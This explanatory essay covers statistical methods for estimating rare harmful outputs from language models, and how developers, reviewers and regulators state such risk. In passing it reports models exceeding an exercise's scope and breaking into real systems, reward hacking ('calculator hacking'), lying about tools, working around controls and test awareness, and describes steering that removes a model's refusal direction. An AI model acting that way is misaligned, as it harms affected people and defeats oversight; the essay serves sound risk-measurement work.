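In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues made their altered models by steering, which means changing the model's internal activity as it writes. They found the direction associated with refusal by comparing the activity that harmful and harmless requests cause, then partly removed it. They could keep the altered model close to the original by blending the two or by returning to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search chose the settings likely to give the most stable weights.

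They applied this to 313 harmful requests and five openly available models. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method could estimate elicitation probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But at that level, 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful output on average, so they are a poor check on the estimates. The comparison also excluded requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful outputs, and these probably include many of the rarest cases.

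Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took its most probable output. When they drew 10,000 outputs per request, 74% of the requests had at least one output graded harmful. Grader error may explain some of that rise, since a grader that wrongly flags an average of one in 10,000 harmless outputs would mark 63% of requests as harmful even if every output were harmless.

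Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem. In the earlier example, harmless outputs make up nearly all of the original model's outputs and half of the altered model's, so each has a weight of about 2. One false flag among the 500 samples would raise the estimate by 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true value. People should check the flagged outputs with the largest weights before using the estimate.

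Yang and colleagues went on to study much rarer events. Instead of steering, they retrained a copy of the model to make the event common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The method needs no examples of the event to start with, but it needs a training signal that points towards it. For events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the retraining. After training, each estimate took only 128 samples from GPT-2, a small, older model. For these events, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

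That is a large improvement, but the events in this comparison were very simple, such as whether a chosen token appears in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose them because their true probability can be calculated closely from the model's own probabilities. The training signal was also obvious: raise the probability of the chosen token. For a harm such as an agent deleting important data, researchers would have to devise a signal that covers all the ways it could happen. If the signal gives too much weight to one way and too little to another, the estimate will have the same flaw as the one that missed the fictional answers.

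Other results suggest caution about very small estimates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) used 8 million generations to study outputs with properties it estimates occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Its method is a random search through possible outputs, guided by a score. Yang and colleagues note that nobody has independently verified the probabilities of its rarest outputs. When they ran this kind of search on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

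Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated a related quantity, the probability that a random input makes a very small model pick a particular token. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, and so estimated the probability as exactly zero. A method that works on the model's internal activity avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. The best-ranked method depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. A developer should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate would be before comparing methods, and should never publish such a zero as evidence of safety.

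### A minimum that is certain

For one fixed prompt, Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound that needs no confidence level. A model's possible outputs form a tree that branches at each token, and each path has a known probability. If a search finds two different harmful outputs with probabilities of 2 in a million and 0.5 in a million, the elicitation probability is at least their sum, 2.5 in a million.

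Nazeri and colleagues steer the model towards harmful branches, much as Angell and colleagues do, but they add up probabilities under the original model, so the search can use any shortcut. Poor steering finds less harmful output and so lowers the bound, but it can't make the bound wrong. Nazeri and colleagues also treat an output as harmful from the point where it first becomes harmful, whatever follows, so they can count the probability of the shared beginning once instead of finding every possible ending.

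This bound can only rise as testing continues, whereas the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval can also fall. This bound has no sampling uncertainty, but it still depends on the grader having labelled the outputs correctly.

A lower bound on the rate of harm can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the true rate may be much higher than the bound. If a prompt causes harm at least once in a million tries, harm is very likely once users have sent it several million times. But a lower bound of 1 in a billion is also correct for a prompt that causes harm half the time. A search that finds no harm gives a lower bound of zero, which is correct for every prompt.

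Adding up the probabilities of harmless outputs and subtracting the total from 1 would give an upper bound on the rate of harmful ones, but there are too many possible outputs for this to be practical. If each of 100 tokens has a 90% probability, the whole output has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000, and most long outputs are far less likely than that. A harmless beginning isn't enough to count an output as harmless, because harmful text may still follow.

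The same arithmetic keeps the lower bound small. A model can express one piece of dangerous information in many ways, and the search will find only some of them. Treating the bound as an estimate of the true probability assumes that the undiscovered outputs add little to the total, which no set of discovered outputs can confirm.

### From one prompt to a deployment

Importance sampling and the lower bound each apply to a single prompt, so a deployment forecast must also account for variation between prompts. An obvious approach is to estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability by importance sampling, then extrapolate from the highest estimates. For 1,000 prompts, 500 samples per prompt would require 500,000 outputs, compared with 10 million at 10,000 per prompt.

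Angell and colleagues tried a modest version of this with 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the split was random, so rewordings of the same request could be in both sets, which made the sets unusually similar. The larger set was also only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. If F(t) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. Applying this formula to a much larger deployment requires an assumption about the tail, because if no test prompt exceeded t, the test results alone give an F(t) of 1 and a predicted chance of zero, whatever the size of the deployment.

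The harm rate is an average over prompts, so it also differs from the risk of the worst prompt. In the worked example, the line implies that the riskiest 1% of prompts contribute about 3.3 harmful outputs per 10,000 uses. Roughly a third of that comes from prompts too rare to expect in a test of 1,000. The average therefore depends less on the extrapolation than the maximum does. The average still applies only to prompts like those in the test, so the developer has to weight it by the share of traffic those prompts make up.

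When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output in a whole deployment, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. Their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 prompts, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives in a day, and nobody has checked the method on billions of prompts.

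They suggest continuing the forecast after release. Each day, a developer could measure elicitation probabilities for a sample of real prompts, refit the line, and estimate how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. Real traffic would include new kinds of prompts as users discover them, so the developer would no longer depend entirely on its chosen test prompts. A new attack could still cause harm before it appeared in the sample.

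## How can one tell whether a stated bound is calibrated?

To check the assumptions behind an interval, a developer needs many intervals that it can compare with known answers, because an interval's width does not show whether those assumptions are right. The developer can get these answers by simulating tests with a true rate it has chosen, holding back some of its data, or waiting to see what happens after release.

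### When Bayesian intervals are calibrated

Bayesian credible intervals are calibrated if each true rate is a random draw from the analyst's prior and the data arise exactly as the model assumes. Among all the cases that produce the same data, the true rates then follow the posterior, so 95% of the 95% credible intervals contain the truth. This guarantee disappears if the prior or the model is wrong, and a small sample can't make up for a poor prior the way a large one can.

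Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, examined this problem in medical risk models with few events. One of their datasets had nine predictors and 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 of whom died within five years. They used a model fitted to these patients to define each patient's "true" risk, simulated 1,000 new datasets from it, and counted how often 90% intervals contained that risk. With five deaths per predictor, intervals from the two Bayesian methods they tested contained the true risk slightly less than 90% of the time for the patients at lowest and highest risk, and slightly more than 90% of the time for those in between. Coverage got worse with fewer deaths.

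This is probably because the priors pull every patient's estimated risk towards the average, which works well for typical patients but gives misleading estimates for others. Partial pooling could similarly understate the risk of a developer's most dangerous prompts.

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, report better results from 4,500 simulated datasets with 2.5 to 10 events per predictor. Their 95% credible intervals had average coverage of 91.7% to 95.5%, depending on the prior and sample size. These averages cover all patients, so coverage could be lower at the extremes. When the fitted model lacked some of the real predictors, Sadatsafavi and Riley compared its intervals with the best probability such a model could give, which may differ from the patient's true risk. The outcomes were also fairly common, affecting 5% to 30% of patients.

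The results also show that good coverage isn't enough for a safety claim. With a flat prior and 2.5 events per predictor, the intervals covered 94.5% of the true values, but only 41.5% of the true values were below the posterior median, where half should have been. The model therefore underestimated risk more often than it overestimated it. About 14% of the true values were above a limit that only 10% should have exceeded. A developer that publishes upper bounds should count the true values above its intervals separately from those below.

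### Simulating tests with a known answer

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, ran a coverage experiment for language-model evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They computed several kinds of interval for every test and counted how many contained the true accuracy.

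The Wald interval and the bootstrap both fell well short of their stated coverage in small tests. The Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage at every test size. The Wilson interval resembles Wald's but calculates the sampling error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't have zero width when the observed rate is zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

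Another experiment used tests of 10 to 300 questions in groups of five, as when several questions concern the same passage of text. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every test size. Adjusting the Wald interval's standard error for the groups, a common remedy, wasn't enough in small tests.

These results are good evidence against the Wald interval and the bootstrap, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian method. The true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior, which guarantees that its intervals are calibrated on average. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions of true accuracy, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide in the smallest tests. None of those distributions was concentrated near the rates of rare harms. In the main experiment, only one true rate in a thousand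 would be below 0.1%.

Rare harms therefore need their own test. The table gives the exact coverage of four 95% intervals for a test of 1,000 independent outputs.

| True harm rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 93% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 90% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 99% | 99% | 0% |

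The zero in the bottom right corner is correct. After a clean test, the central 95% credible interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%, which is entirely above the true rate of 0.001%. Any harmful output would move the interval higher, so no test result can produce an interval that contains the true rate. This error is cautious because it overstates the rate, and a developer can avoid it by stating only an upper bound. The Wald interval's misses are more dangerous because nearly all of them are the zero-width intervals that follow a clean test.

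McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, found the same decline for the Wald interval with about 600 trials. Its coverage was 93.1% at an event rate of 1 in 100, 45.2% at 1 in 1,000 and 5.8% at 1 in 10,000. Coverage depends mainly on the expected number of events, so more trials can restore it. With about 24 expected events, its coverage was 93.1% at every rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but at 1 in a million, expecting 24 events requires 24 million trials.

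A tester can't judge whether a test was large enough from the number of observed events alone. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that this is circular, because inferring the expected number of events from the observed number relies on the kind of approximation being checked. They conclude that neither the Wald nor the Wilson interval is always valid, while the Clopper-Pearson interval is conservative but safe.

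A developer who already has a good idea of the rate could use a better interval than Clopper-Pearson. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) describes intervals adjusted to have the right average coverage under a chosen prior. For rates near zero, they can be shorter and better calibrated than the Wilson interval, but their coverage may be poor if the true rate is far from what the prior predicts.

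For a real safety test, the developer should simulate the whole procedure. This means choosing true rates between, say, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, generating outputs that cluster by prompt, adding the grader's mistakes, applying the actual stopping rule, and counting how often the published bound falls below the true rate. The simulation can't test for problems that nobody has thought to include.

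### Scoring forecasts of held-out data

Testing on real data can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. The developer estimates the harm rate from part of its data, forecasts the number of harmful outputs in the rest, and compares the forecast with the actual count. This test is stricter than the posterior predictive checks in the glioma study, which compared the model with the data the researchers had used to fit it.

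The log score measures how good such a forecast was. If the forecast gave probability P(k) to each possible count k, and the actual count was j, then

log score = log P(j)

The log score works like the ELPD from the glioma study, except that it uses the probability of a count instead of the height of a probability density curve. Scores closer to zero are better. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) explains that the log score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something they don't believe.

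Percentage error is more familiar but works badly for rare counts. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer forecasts exactly that, and the held-out data contain 10,000 uses. The expected count is one, but 37% of the time there will be no harmful outputs, and calculating the percentage error would mean dividing by zero. If there are two, the error is 50%, even though the forecast rate was exactly right. *Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020) rejects percentage error and similar measures for counts and recommends evaluating the full predictive distribution.

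In the same example, the perfect forecast has a log score of −1.0 if the count is zero or one, and −1.7 if it is two. An overconfident forecast of 1 in a million scores −0.01 for a count of zero, −4.6 for one and −9.9 for two. Over many such datasets, the perfect forecast would average −1.3 and the overconfident one −4.9. But the overconfident forecast scores higher when the count is zero, so one good score is weak evidence that a forecaster is good.

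The log score is minus infinity if the forecast gave the actual count a probability of zero. This can happen by accident when a forecast consists of simulated draws and none of them equals the actual count. The developer can avoid it by using an exact formula, such as the beta-binomial, or by smoothing the draws.

### Checking a forecast after release

Held-out data still come from before the release, so they can't show whether the forecast holds for a new model and new users. OpenAI's deployment simulation makes forecasts that can be checked against rates after release. Its largest miss was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

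Williams and colleagues published each forecast as a single rate, but we can work out an interval from that rate and the sample size. They used a smoothed rate, (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the number of replies. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three cases. The smoothed rate is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior, which gives a 95% credible interval of 0.4 to 4.0 per 100,000. The Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly wider, at 0.3 to 4.4. The actual rate was about eight times the upper end of either interval.

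Chance variation in the outcome doesn't explain the gap. The researchers checked about 700,000 conversations after release, so a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 means about 246 cases. The 95% predictive interval, which allows for chance in both samples, was 2 to 30 cases.

Intervals based on sampling error alone were too narrow for many of the other forecasts too. For all 20 categories, the same calculation gives 95% predictive intervals that contain only about 11 of the 20 outcomes, so a developer that published them would have been badly overconfident.

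### Widening the interval with past errors

The missing uncertainty comes from differences between the simulation and real use, and past forecast errors show how large those differences tend to be. Williams and colleagues list forecasts and outcomes for nine kinds of disallowed content in each of the two previous releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across these 18 pairs, the natural logarithm of the actual rate divided by the forecast has a root mean square of 0.66, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.9-fold. The largest error was fourfold, for GPT-5.2's help with violent wrongdoing, where the forecast was 6.2 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 24.9.

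On a log scale, the variance from sampling error is about 1/3.5 for the calculator-hacking forecast. Adding the variance from past errors gives

1/3.5 + 0.66² ≈ 0.72

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, 0.85. The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 9.0 per 100,000, a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.85), or about 5.3, in each direction from the estimate. This interval is slightly too wide because the past errors already include some sampling error.

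The next table shows how each version of the forecast would have scored when about 246 cases appeared.

| Uncertainty included | 95% predictive interval for cases | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation only, with the rate fixed at 1.7 per 100,000 | 6 to 19 | about −510 |
| Also sampling error in the forecast | 2 to 30 | about −55 |
| Also past forecast errors | 1 to 65 | about −13 |

Even the widest interval misses the outcome by a factor of almost four, but its log score is far better. Widening an accurate forecast lowers its log score only slightly. The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was almost exact, and the same adjustment would have lowered its log score only from about −6 to −8. OpenAI's planned tests scored single rates, as in the first row, so a forecast could not score better by including more uncertainty.

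The widened intervals contain the outcome in 19 of the 20 categories, which matches their stated 95% coverage. That is encouraging, but a true coverage of 85% could also produce this result. The 20 forecasts share a model, a grader and a simulation, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

A simpler method doesn't assume a bell curve. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the 18 earlier ones, it has a 1 in 19 chance of being the largest. A range of fourfold in each direction, the size of the largest earlier error, should therefore cover the next outcome about 95% of the time. This range also contains every outcome for GPT-5.4 except calculator hacking.

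Both methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones, which can fail in cases like calculator hacking. All 18 earlier errors concerned disallowed content, which depends mostly on the conversation, while calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool that the simulation may have reproduced badly. For the next release, the developer could use a separate set of errors for misbehaviour of this kind. GPT-5.4 provides nine such errors, the largest of them 21-fold. With that many, the ranking method can support at most 90% coverage, using a range that extends 21-fold in each direction. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would become a range of about 0.5 to 210.

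That range is too wide for many decisions. OpenAI says it has fixed the suspected cause, so a smaller allowance may be reasonable. But the developer would then rely on its explanation of the error instead of its track record, and it can't test that explanation until the next release.

### Harms that have never happened

Developers can check calibration many times on common failures. With 20 categories and three releases, a developer has 60 forecasts to compare with outcomes. If the forecasts were independent and the 95% intervals were calibrated, about three outcomes would fall outside their intervals, though as many as seven could by chance. Each new release adds 20 comparisons, so serious overconfidence should become clear within a few releases.

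A catastrophe that has never happened provides almost no record for checking calibration. Suppose one forecaster puts its probability at 1 in 1,000 per release and another at 1 in a million. After 100 releases without a catastrophe, their total log scores differ by only 0.1, so the record favours the lower estimate by a factor of 1.1. Yet the two forecasts might justify very different decisions about whether to release a model. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the lower estimate, but the forecasts are meant to help prevent one.

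A better score would not solve this problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, identify limits on how scores can be used to assess the extreme end of a distribution. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites this result and adds that small differences in expected scores don't imply similar tails. Even where a suitable score exists, evaluating rare events can take a very large sample.

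A developer can still test its method on milder harms that are rare relative to a small sample. It could draw 1,000 conversations from its logs, use them to state a bound for a failure that occurs about once in 10,000 conversations, and compare the bound with the rate in the full logs. Repeating this for many failures and many samples would show whether the method works when a sample contains no cases. Applying the result to a catastrophe requires assuming that the catastrophe would arise in much the same way as the milder failures, which the logs can't confirm.

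## What do developers and regulators now say about uncertainty?

Developers usually report observed misbehaviour as counts and percentages but describe catastrophic risk with words such as "low". Readers can often calculate an uncertainty interval from the counts, but not from these words.

### Counts and their denominators

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval for this rate is 10% to 36%. That range applies only to this exercise under these conditions.

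The choice of denominator matters even more in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many training environments and evaluations unrelated to hacking.

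An interval around either rate would be too narrow if it treated the four incidents as independent. All four happened in evaluations from the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet, so they are closer to one event than to four.

The wider search could also have missed cases. A first filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is above 47% (0.473⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find.

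Other published figures are harder to interpret as harm rates. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts interventions, including some on harmless requests. The September system card for Fable 5.1 reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is the result of a search for failures rather than a rate.

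OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing harm rates for real traffic. Its deployment simulation study reports both forecasts and outcomes. Google DeepMind's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A change shows whether the new model did better on the test, but not how often either model failed.

The last column of the table adds an exact 95% interval where the count allows one.

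| Date | Statement | Denominator | Tests or deployment | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro: change in content-safety results | Automated test prompts | Tests | None possible from a change alone |
| 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4: calculator hacking in 35.2 of 100,000 replies | About 700,000 conversations | Deployment | 31 to 40 per 100,000 |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1: worked around controls in "fewer than 0.01%" | Monitored completions | Internal use | Needs the count |
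| Sept 2026 | Anthropic, several models: four break-ins | 481 million transcripts | Mostly tests and training | Misleading, because the four share a cause |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5: unsanctioned actions in 9 runs | 43 runs | Test without cyber safeguards | 10% to 36% |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic: catastrophic risk from misalignment is "low" | None | Models in existence by 15 July | None |

### From "very low" to "low"

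The last row comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts in ways its developer would reject, rather than simply making mistakes. Anthropic has rated this risk since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same words. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

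The August report raised the rating to "low". Mowshowitz writes in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The September card attributes this to the recent incidents in cyber evaluations. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

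It can make sense to raise a risk rating when uncertainty grows, even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose a developer's median estimate is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, with a 95% range extending tenfold in each direction. If the distribution is a bell curve on a log scale, the average probability is about 2 in 100,000. If the range widens to a hundredfold in each direction, the median stays the same but the average rises to about 16 in 100,000. Anthropic told readers its uncertainty had grown, but the word "low" doesn't show by how much.

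The reasoning behind the ratings resembles a Bayesian analysis without the numbers. The April report splits the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. To judge the first, Anthropic starts from its experience with earlier models, none of which had shown signs of dangerous, consistently pursued goals. It gives that record less weight than before because capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to this model than between previous releases. This is similar to discounting a historical prior, except that a statistician would have to state the size of the discount.

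Some of the evidence also lacks an error rate. Before training on tasks, Anthropic screens them for flaws that could reward bad behaviour. The April report says the company has "not quantified the effectiveness" of this screening, which caught many flawed tasks but missed some.

The August report has a more elaborate argument. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the details of the training process, and the alignment tests. According to Anthropic, each of these on its own makes such misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

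The combined strength of four such arguments depends on how much they overlap. Suppose the probability of hidden misalignment starts at 50% and each argument alone would reduce it to 20%. If the arguments are independent, all four together reduce it to 0.4%. If they all rely on the same assumption, such as that the model can't hide its intentions, the probability could stay near 20%.

Verbal labels also leave readers to supply their own numbers. The August report describes catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose that means a 60% chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10%. If the probability of such misalignment is 10%, the chance that it exists and its harm goes unmitigated is 4%. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1 in 1,000 would get 0.04%.

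Mowshowitz objects more basically that these claims can't simply be multiplied, because their probabilities are not independent. If a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody had noticed, the company's detection methods must already have failed, so its mitigations would probably fail too. The chance that the mitigations fail therefore has to be estimated on the assumption that detection has failed. Mowshowitz also notes that the report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than the risk from one source, so an overall rating of "very low" can't be right.

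According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act without being caught. In a hypothetical example, the chance of such capabilities is 5%, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if they exist and 0.01% if they don't. The total risk is about 0.11%, and a full distribution would show that more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 5% chance that the capabilities exist.

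Other developers say less about the overall risk, at least in the documents that Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, compares in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. Redwood credits Meta's report on its Muse Spark model with combining the evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. It rates this notably better than xAI's card for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's card includes substantially more relevant evidence than xAI's.

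Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. For example, hardly any event short of a catastrophe could show that a risk rating of "low" was wrong.

### What METR accepted and what it didn't

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

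They were much more critical of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Doubt about an assessment's methods is a serious objection, even from reviewers who agree with its conclusion. Suppose an assessment would conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who already thought there was an 80% chance that the risk was low should move only to 86% after reading that it concluded "low". Reviewers' reasons for agreeing matter too, because a rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to be reconsidered with each more capable model.

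Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked the text. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which the October reviewers did not have.

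METR had also questioned the evidence behind earlier ratings. In March, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment tests for Opus 4.6, which may have been reduced by the model's awareness that it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from automated AI research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Readers can compare that range with a threshold, and later evidence could show it to be wrong.

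### What the rules ask for

No rule described here requires a developer to publish an interval for a harm rate. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a probability. Signatories agree to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, a term that covers large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. These estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A company can give a probability distribution, but the code also allows a risk matrix or a risk score, and it lists "moderate" as an example of a score.

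The code is stricter about the tests behind an estimate. Evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes external validity, or how well the results hold outside the test. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide which risks are acceptable, and the code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one thing to consider. A developer could use a record of past forecasts and outcomes for this, such as the one OpenAI has begun to build. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary.

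Companies can sign the voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission start fining providers a year later. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance by other means.

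California's SB 53 has applied directly to developers since January 2026. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must release "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets no numerical threshold for probability, so a developer can comply by describing the risk in words.

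SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception should protect a developer whose honest and reasonable forecast proves wrong, but not one that reports a bound it knows is too low. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to the California law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Like the California law, it requires companies to describe how they manage severe risks, but not to give a probability or an interval.

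NIST gives the most explicit advice on statistics. Its AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, was an initial public draft when Princeton researchers responded to it on 31 March 2026. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis and quantifying uncertainty. Like NIST's AI 800-3, it separates variation between outputs from variation between questions.

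The draft also acknowledges that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". Intervals based on sampling error were too narrow for OpenAI's forecasts for the same reason. AI 800-2 mainly concerns what models can do. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity, because an average can hide a rare but very damaging failure.

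### Reporting incidents is not estimating rates

The rules are much more precise about single incidents. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act's limit is 72 hours. The EU code's deadline for an initial report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

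Incident reports count incidents but not how many times the model was used, so they don't give a rate on their own. If two developers each report two incidents in a year, but one model handled 10 billion uses and the other 100 million, the observed rates differ a hundredfold. Several incident categories in SB 53 also require a death or an injury, so a developer could see a dangerous behaviour many times before having to report it under those categories.

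A year without reports is informative only if the developer would have noticed an incident. One of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped the company find it sooner.

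## Should developers have to publish full predictive distributions?

Suppose two developers each report a rate of one harmful output per 10,000 tests. Model A produced 10 harmful outputs in 100,000 tests, and model B produced 1 in 10,000. If the tests were independent and representative, a uniform prior gives the results in the table.

| | Model A (10 in 100,000) | Model B (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
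| Posterior mean of the harm rate | 1.1 in 10,000 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| 95% upper bound | 1.7 in 10,000 | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 | 58% | 74% |
| Probability that it exceeds 2 in 10,000 | 1% | 41% |
| Probability that it exceeds 5 in 10,000 | almost 0 | 4% |
| 95% predictive interval for incidents in a million uses | 53 to 188 | 23 to 560 |

A regulator that wants the harm rate to be below 2 in 10,000 can be fairly comfortable with model A but not with model B, and the reported rate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't show this difference. For model B, "best estimate" is also ambiguous, because the posterior peaks at 1 in 10,000 but has a median of 1.7 in 10,000 and a mean of 2.0 in 10,000.

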